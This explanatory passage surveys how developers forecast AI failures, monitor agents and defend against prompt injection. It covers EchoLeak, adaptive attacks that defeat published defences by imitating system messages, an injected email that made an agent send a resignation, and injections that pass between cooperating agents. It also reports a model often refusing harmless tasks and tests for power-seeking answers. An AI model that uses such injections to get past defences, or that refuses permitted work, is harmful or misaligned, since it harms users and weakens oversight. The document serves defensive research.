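Better assessors are possible. These had no access to the model's internal activity, and the most accurate model in the test was a version of GPT-4o from 2024. In experiments on 20 datasets, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that assessors often predicted a model's squared error better when they were trained to predict a measure that gives less weight to extreme errors, and their predictions were then converted to squared error. None of this work tested assessors against attackers. An assessor that reads only the question is itself a learned model, and someone could word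 a hard or hostile request so that it resembles an easy one.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

An assessor needs examples of failure to learn from, but careful testing may produce none even if the model will fail thousands of times in use. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^10,000. At p = 0.0003 this chance is about 5 percent, so 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out rates below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

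A language model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that it refuses once may succeed on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording one answer per prompt. A prompt that works once in a thousand attempts usually looks harmless in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability shows how close the model is to failing.

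They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. For a prompt with elicitation probability p, they compute the score −log(−log p). They fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the highest probability. In the made-up example in the table, the engineers have measured the first two rows and forecast the others.

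| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 12.9% |

Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 multiplied −log p by two thirds, so the forecast applies the same factor for each further tenfold increase. Although no prompt in the test worked more than once in a hundred attempts, the developer should expect one that works about once in eight.

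Many low-risk prompts can together pose a high risk. If 10,000 people each send a prompt with a 0.01 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, by combining measured and extrapolated probabilities.

One test of the method used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous information to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000. Some forecasts were much further off, so the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because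 they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because this takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and looked for useful information in any wording. There, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. The method also worked in a test without hostile users, in which the researchers varied a chatbot's standing instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

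The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the source or attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, and they name both as open problems. A thousand prompts from ordinary users would be little help in predicting the success of someone who spends a week refining a single jailbreak. They also expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they tested it only up to a few hundred thousand. Extrapolating from a thousand prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, about twice as many as the tests covered.

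### Predicting an agent's next steps

Language models increasingly work as agents that take many steps on a user's behalf, and a series of steps that each look harmless may lead to a harmful result. A run-time monitor estimates, at each step, the chance that the agent will later reach an unsafe state. Wang and Wei (2025) built such a monitor, *ProbGuard*, first known as Pro2Guard.

An expert first lists the facts that matter for safety. For a household robot these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of facts is a state. The monitor counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 steps, or 17 percent. Possible moves that never occurred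 in the records get a small probability instead of zero.

The monitor can then calculate the chance of failure. Suppose that, while the stove is on, the robot has a 10 percent chance at each step of staying away too long, a 40 percent chance of turning the stove off and finishing safely, and a 50 percent chance of neither. The chance that it eventually stays away too long is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 percent, so the chance that it remains safe is 80 percent. The monitor would intervene if the operator had set a threshold of 90 percent, but would wait if the threshold were 70 percent.

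Wang and Wei tried two responses on simulated household tasks. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions and let it continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

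Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but it prevented most of the useful work too. Warnings allowed far more of the useful work and still prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes.

They also applied the monitor to a driving simulator, where a useful warning has to leave time to brake. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a collision or a broken traffic rule. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second ahead. The shortest warning was useless because a single check by the monitor took about 0.1 seconds. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest lead time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe scenario, so its warnings did not separate safe scenarios from unsafe ones.

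The probabilities are rough. Wang and Wei calculate that a formal guarantee on their accuracy would take between 185 and about 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the setting and the kind of guarantee, but they used 30. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the expert's list included everything that affects what the agent does next. If the robot behaves differently when a visitor is in the house but the list omits visitors, recording more runs will not correct the forecast.

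### Risky tasks and risky runs

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a similar monitor for office agents, which may read confidential data and later send it outside the company. They recorded 357 runs of 40 tasks. On 72 runs set aside for testing, the monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and gave false alarms on 11.8 percent of safe runs.

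Most of this success may come from recognising the type of task. Agents committed a violation in all 100 runs of research and communication tasks and in 80 of 100 runs of data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the other 157 runs. A rule that flagged every task of these two types before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97 percent), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent). If this rule does as well as the monitor, the monitor is hardly predicting what an agent will do. The violation rates may also be too high, because the labelling program based its labels on which tools an agent used and could not check whether confidential details had been removed from an email.

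Many failure predictors share this problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10 percent risk of failure and every run of the second a 90 percent risk uses no information about individual runs. Yet given a random failed run and a random successful run from the 20, it has a 90 percent chance of rating the failed run as riskier, counting ties as half. When both runs are of the same task, it does no better than chance.

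The usual score for these monitors, AUROC, is based on comparing failed runs with successful ones. On larger collections, more than 99.9 percent of these comparisons involve different tasks or different agents, so the score mostly measures difficulty. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same agent, monitors that looked at the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping runs early saved computation only once a monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents.

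Knowing which tasks are risky is still useful because a company can require a person's approval for them or refuse to give them to an agent. The company makes this decision before the agent starts, and does not need a monitor that watches every step for this.

Several groups have looked for better signals in the run itself. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains an alarm on records that show only whether each run finally succeeded, and *Dream2Discern* (2026) trains on harder variations of recorded runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe FailFast–RestartSmart, a method that learns from successful and failed runs of the same task. This seems the right kind of training data, because a predictor cannot use task difficulty to distinguish the successful runs from the failed ones.

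Signals from early in an agent's run may only weakly predict whether it will fail. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to state their confidence at every step as they searched for answers to hard questions. Confidence at the end of a run distinguished right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60, and nine tenths of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining several signals did not help.

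Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing course. On one set of questions, 87 percent of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, and runs averaged more than eight. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the final answer if the agent drops that line two steps later. They found it more effective to let an agent finish and restart it if its final confidence was low. This works for research questions, where a second attempt can correct a wrong answer, but restarting an agent that has emailed a confidential file cannot undo the damage.

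### What acting on a forecast costs

Acting on an accurate forecast can make results worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when agents would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64 percent of the time without these interventions and at most 38.5 percent of the time with them.

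The explanation is that an intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the system rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils, then the success rate changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d

The system helps only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures it rescues and d is the share of successes it spoils. In a trial on simulated household tasks, another agent failed 89 percent of the time, and the system rescued 12 percent of its failures but spoiled 56 percent of its successes. The threshold was therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or 82 percent, so intervening should have helped slightly, and it did. In a larger test, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. If the same agent had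 failed only half the time, with the same r and d, intervening would have lowered its success rate by 22 percentage points.

Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points, because agents often fail to recover after a correction. Adjusting the predictor's confidence did not reliably help. On the household tasks, an adjustment based on question-answering data made the predictor intervene too rarely, and it did worse than the unadjusted version.

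The defender also has to decide how much worse a harmful outcome is than an unfinished task. In Wang and Wei's household tests, switching from warnings to stops at the same threshold prevented about 11 more unsafe outcomes per 100 tasks but left about 37 more tasks unfinished. The stricter response is therefore justified only if an unsafe outcome is more than about three times as bad as an unfinished task, which is clearly true of a kitchen fire but may not be true of a badly stacked shelf.

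This calculation depends heavily on how common unsafe runs are. Two fifths of the unmonitored household runs ended unsafely, and more than half of the office runs used to test *SafetyDrift* contained a violation. If only one run in 10,000 were unsafe, nearly all of the monitor's alarms would be false, as with other detectors of rare events, and operators would soon stop reading them.

Forecasts of safety can also do harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on a model because it comes with an assessor. A developer might release a model because of a forecast of low risk, or a company might stop reviewing a type of task that its monitor rates as safe. If the forecast is wrong, they have given up protection that they might have kept without it.

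Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without intervention before turning such a system on. A trial of this size is enough to reveal a loss as large as MiniMax-M2.1's, but it is much less informative about rare attacks, because 50 ordinary tasks will probably not include one.

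## All three measures applied to prompt injection

Suppose the company with the spam filter also gives its employees a language-model assistant that reads their mail and can send messages for them. Anyone who knows an employee's address can then send the model text, including hidden instructions to forward private mail. Developers of real assistants have responded to reported cases of prompt injection, built in protection beforehand, and searched for attacks before outsiders could find them.

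### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database their own command separately from whatever was typed in the field, so the database never treats the typed text as a command.

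A language model has no such separate channel for data. It computes each new word from all the text before it, including both the user's request and the email. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to treat the marked text as data rather than instructions. But this behavior is learned, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Deleting every instruction from incoming mail would not work either, because the assistant sometimes needs those instructions. If a user says "Do what Anna asks in her last email", the assistant should carry out Anna's request. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, it should report the same request without acting on it. How the assistant should treat an instruction depends on what the user wanted, which the model has to infer.

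### Fixing reported cases

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant connected to companies' internal data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a specially written email could lead Copilot to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the flaw. By June 2025 it was familiar enough that The Hacker News (2025) referred to "flaws like EchoLeak" when describing the layers of defence around Google's Gemini.

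Microsoft's patch protected Copilot's users from this flaw, but it could not give the underlying model a separate input channel for data, so emails might still mislead Copilot by other routes. Strictly, a fix is reactive only if someone has used the flaw in an attack, whereas EchoLeak was a reported vulnerability. The developer is in much the same position either way, because it learns of one route, closes it and has to guess which similar routes exist.

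*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google handles reports of these attacks in Gmail, Docs and its other office programs. The reports come from Google's own testers, automated searches, outside researchers whom Google rewards, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new and assign it to a team. In urgent cases they change a setting or block a text pattern, which takes effect sooner than retraining the model.

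Google then generates variants of the attack, retrains its filters on some of them and tests the filters on the rest. It also attacks its own programs with a defence switched on and then off to measure the defence's effect.

Text patterns are quick to add but catch a narrow range of attacks, as the Rapid Response experiment showed with jailbreaks. Retrained filters should catch more. But if the same generator produces the training and test variants, a good test score shows only that the filter has learned that generator's variations, and an attacker may think of others. Gavish says that hardening Gemini has made attacks succeed less often, but gives no success rates.

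### Training a model to rank its instructions

A developer can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's rules come first and the user's requests second, while text in emails and web pages has no authority. The training examples include emails with hidden instructions, and the model learns to finish the user's task without following them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) classes this method among the defences that rely on learned behaviour and so give no hard guarantee.

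The results for MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains models to resist injections, depend heavily on the test. Its developers reported that 2 percent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a public collection of office, banking and travel tasks with injections hidden in the material that the agent reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then attacked it with a search designed to adapt to the defence, and 96 percent of attacks succeeded.

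Nasr and colleagues got past training-based defences in most of their attempts by imitating messages from the system itself. The model treated the attacker's text as more authoritative than it was. A model that judges authority partly from a text's wording will remain vulnerable to this, because the attacker chooses the wording.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign and 11 other published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used three kinds of automated attack and a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

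| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96 to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden check that attackers are assumed not to know | 2 | 95% for one, above 80% for the other |

The rates come from different tests, so they do not show which kind of defence is best. The figure in the last entry is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as that of a model with no defence.

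These tests were demanding because the attackers had a great deal of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see each filter's confidence score. Someone who emails a company's assistant may get no such feedback. But keeping a check secret gave little protection. One of the hidden checks runs the model a second time on a harmless task to see whether it takes the same actions. An automated attack given no information about this check still succeeded 76 percent of the time.

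Many of the injections that got past the filters looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of real mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or unsophisticated attackers. None of the 12 defences limited what the assistant could do once an injection had succeeded against every model involved.

### Limits outside the model

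An assistant that cannot send messages will not leak mail by sending it, whatever the mail contains. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The company's assistant has all three. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) describes Meta's "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of these properties in any session without human approval.

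The company could therefore let the assistant read all mail but require an employee to approve each message it sends. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar rule for its browser agent, which asks for confirmation before certain steps, such as buying something or sending an email. This works as long as people read what they approve, but Willison warns that people who receive such requests all day start to accept them automatically.

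### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, lets an assistant both read and send mail, but fixes the plan before the assistant reads anything untrusted. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools such as the mail program, but never sees the mail. The quarantined model reads the mail but has no tools.

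In one of Willison's examples, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address and sends the reminder there. The program refers to the address by a variable name, so the privileged model does not need the address itself.

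An interpreter, ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record where the email came from and who may read it. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. Since the address came from the email, the interpreter marks it as untrusted too. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks its policy for outgoing mail. If the address counts as trusted under that policy, the interpreter sends the reminder. If not, the assistant can ask the user.

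Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and the program accepts only an address from it, so at worst it returns the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Under the 2023 design, the stranger would then receive the reminder, or a confidential document if the user had asked the assistant to send one. CaMeL's tags and policy are meant to prevent this.

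Peters-Gill and colleagues state the guarantee that the assistant's use of tools stays within a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch. For example, if the program deletes a meeting when an email says it is cancelled, an attacker can have the meeting deleted by claiming that it is cancelled, but cannot make the same program forward the user's mail. Like a certificate for an image classifier, the guarantee is limited in scope, but within that scope it holds however badly the quarantined model behaves.

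*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) used computer-checked proofs to compare the design with and without tags. In its example, the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email with access to private notes. Without tags, an injection can make the model copy the notes into the reply, which the program then sends. With tags, any answer based on the notes counts as private, so the interpreter never sends it. The proof covers everything the quarantined model might do, but only for this one plan. The rule is also strict enough to block a harmless reply.

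### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

Writing the whole plan in advance makes some tasks harder. An ordinary agent can look at a file and then decide what to do with it, while CaMeL's privileged model has to write instructions for handling a file it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output before CaMeL could do reasonably well. Even then, in a test of 112 industrial tasks with several cooperating agents, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. The loss might be larger or smaller for a single mail assistant, but it probably shrinks as models get better at planning.

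CaMeL also takes longer. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than defences that only add wording or a filter.

Someone has to write the policies, and may get them wrong. *CaMeL* acknowledges this burden, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that most users cannot judge which permissions are risky. If the company's policy trusts every address inside the company, an injection can still send one employee's salary details to another.

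CaMeL's interpreter checks each action only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a rule that staff must approve disconnecting a computer. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL detects this only at the disconnection step, after running the earlier steps. Their extension checks the whole plan before it starts and has the privileged model repair any fault. It can also enforce rules about what must happen eventually, such as closing every ticket that the plan opens. To keep the check manageable, it simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

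A policy that limits a model's actions can't ensure that the text it writes is true. If the user asks only for a summary of their mail, an instruction hidden in the mail can still make the summary false, and the user may act on it.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, summarised it and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. They hid an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

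The researchers prove that this weakness is hard to avoid. If a system has more than one agent and any source of untrusted text, and users can ask agents to pass results to one another, some request will let the untrusted text shape an agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks all tool output from the instruction channel.

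Multi-CaMeL was tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate protection had crossed from one agent to another as an instruction. On the industrial tasks, the completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with separate protection.

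### Searching for injections before outsiders find them

OpenAI looks for injections with a language model that it trained to attack its browser agent. It used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows it how the agent would reason and respond. The attacking model can then revise the injection and try again several times. Outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expects its search to have an advantage over theirs.

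In one case the search planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the search also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

OpenAI uses the findings to train new versions of the agent against the attacking model, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. In December 2025 it announced that all users had received a version hardened in this way. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. When it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate that technique in the same process, which adds a reactive element.

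Google DeepMind describes its own adversarial testing in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The Hacker News reported Google's warning that attackers also increasingly use automated search to adapt their attacks, which makes basic defences ineffective.

Repairing a weakness that testers have found is normally a preventive measure. The search for weaknesses becomes predictive when a developer uses its results to forecast what outsiders will try next and decide what to fix first. The developer could easily score the forecast by counting how many of the outsiders' later attacks the search had already found. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include such a count, or attack success rates from before or after retraining.

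A search can find attacks, but failing to find any does not prove that there are none. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A company relying on the automated search would have missed the danger in nearly a third of the scenarios.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose the automated search finds 50 weaknesses and human testers find 40, 20 of which the automated search also found. The automated search therefore found half of the testers' weaknesses. If it also found half of all weaknesses, there are about 100 in total, and both searches missed about 30. The true number is probably higher, because weaknesses that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other. The estimate also doesn't cover kinds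 of attack that neither search could have produced.

Since retraining can introduce new weaknesses, a developer has to search for them again after each update. The developer should also test the agent with attacks from a different source, because otherwise the tests may show only that the agent has learned to resist one particular attacker.

### Success rates in 2026

Newer models resist injections much better than those of 2025. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic reported the best result yet seen on an injection test by the outside company Gray Swan. By September, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external injection test. According to the system card for Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, as quoted by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks in coding tasks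 succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8.

Rates this low can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's test allowed 200 attempts in each scenario. If each attempt had a 0.41 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 56 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some tasks are easier to attack than others.

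The independent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, published in October 2026, show large differences between models. The table gives their results for the multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
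| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

A model can have a low rate without being hard to fool. Flash Lite completed little more than a quarter of the ordinary tasks, so it may also have lacked the ability to complete the attackers' tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, but none of them adapted to the model. Even for fixed attacks like these, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent. At that rate, sending one attack to each of 1,000 employees would produce about four successes. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating the result as proof of immunity, and note that large tests with adaptive attacks have broken every leading model they covered.

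### What each measure assumed, caught and missed

| Measure | What it assumes | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes and filters based on known attacks (reactive) | New attacks resemble known ones | EchoLeak, once someone had reported it | 71 to more than 90% of adaptive attacks on four filters |
| Training to resist injected instructions (preventive) | The model can tell whose instructions it is reading | 98% of fixed attacks, for MetaSecAlign | 96% of adaptive attacks on MetaSecAlign |
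| CaMeL (preventive) | The user's request is trustworthy and the policies are right | All but 0.2% of fixed attacks, with several agents | Instructions passed between agents, and false text in summaries |
| Automated search (predictive) | Outsiders will find what the search finds | The resignation email, and strategies that human testers had missed | 31% of the cases in which people succeeded, in Nasr and colleagues' comparison |

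Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), called prompt injection an unsolved problem at a conference in June 2026. Fogel argued, Poireault reports, that models cannot reliably give the developer, the user and retrieved text different privileges. OpenAI also considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Attacks rarely succeed against the newest models, but those results cover only particular attacks and do not show that the problem is solved. CaMeL enforces a boundary from outside the model, but it cannot complete some tasks as a result.

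Fogel advises limiting the damage an agent can do after a successful injection. The company could watch the assistant's actions as they happen, stop it automatically when they look wrong, and give it passwords that soon expire. Such limits can also fail. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it contained every command the attack needed. In other cases, an agent's own output changed the boundaries that were supposed to contain it.
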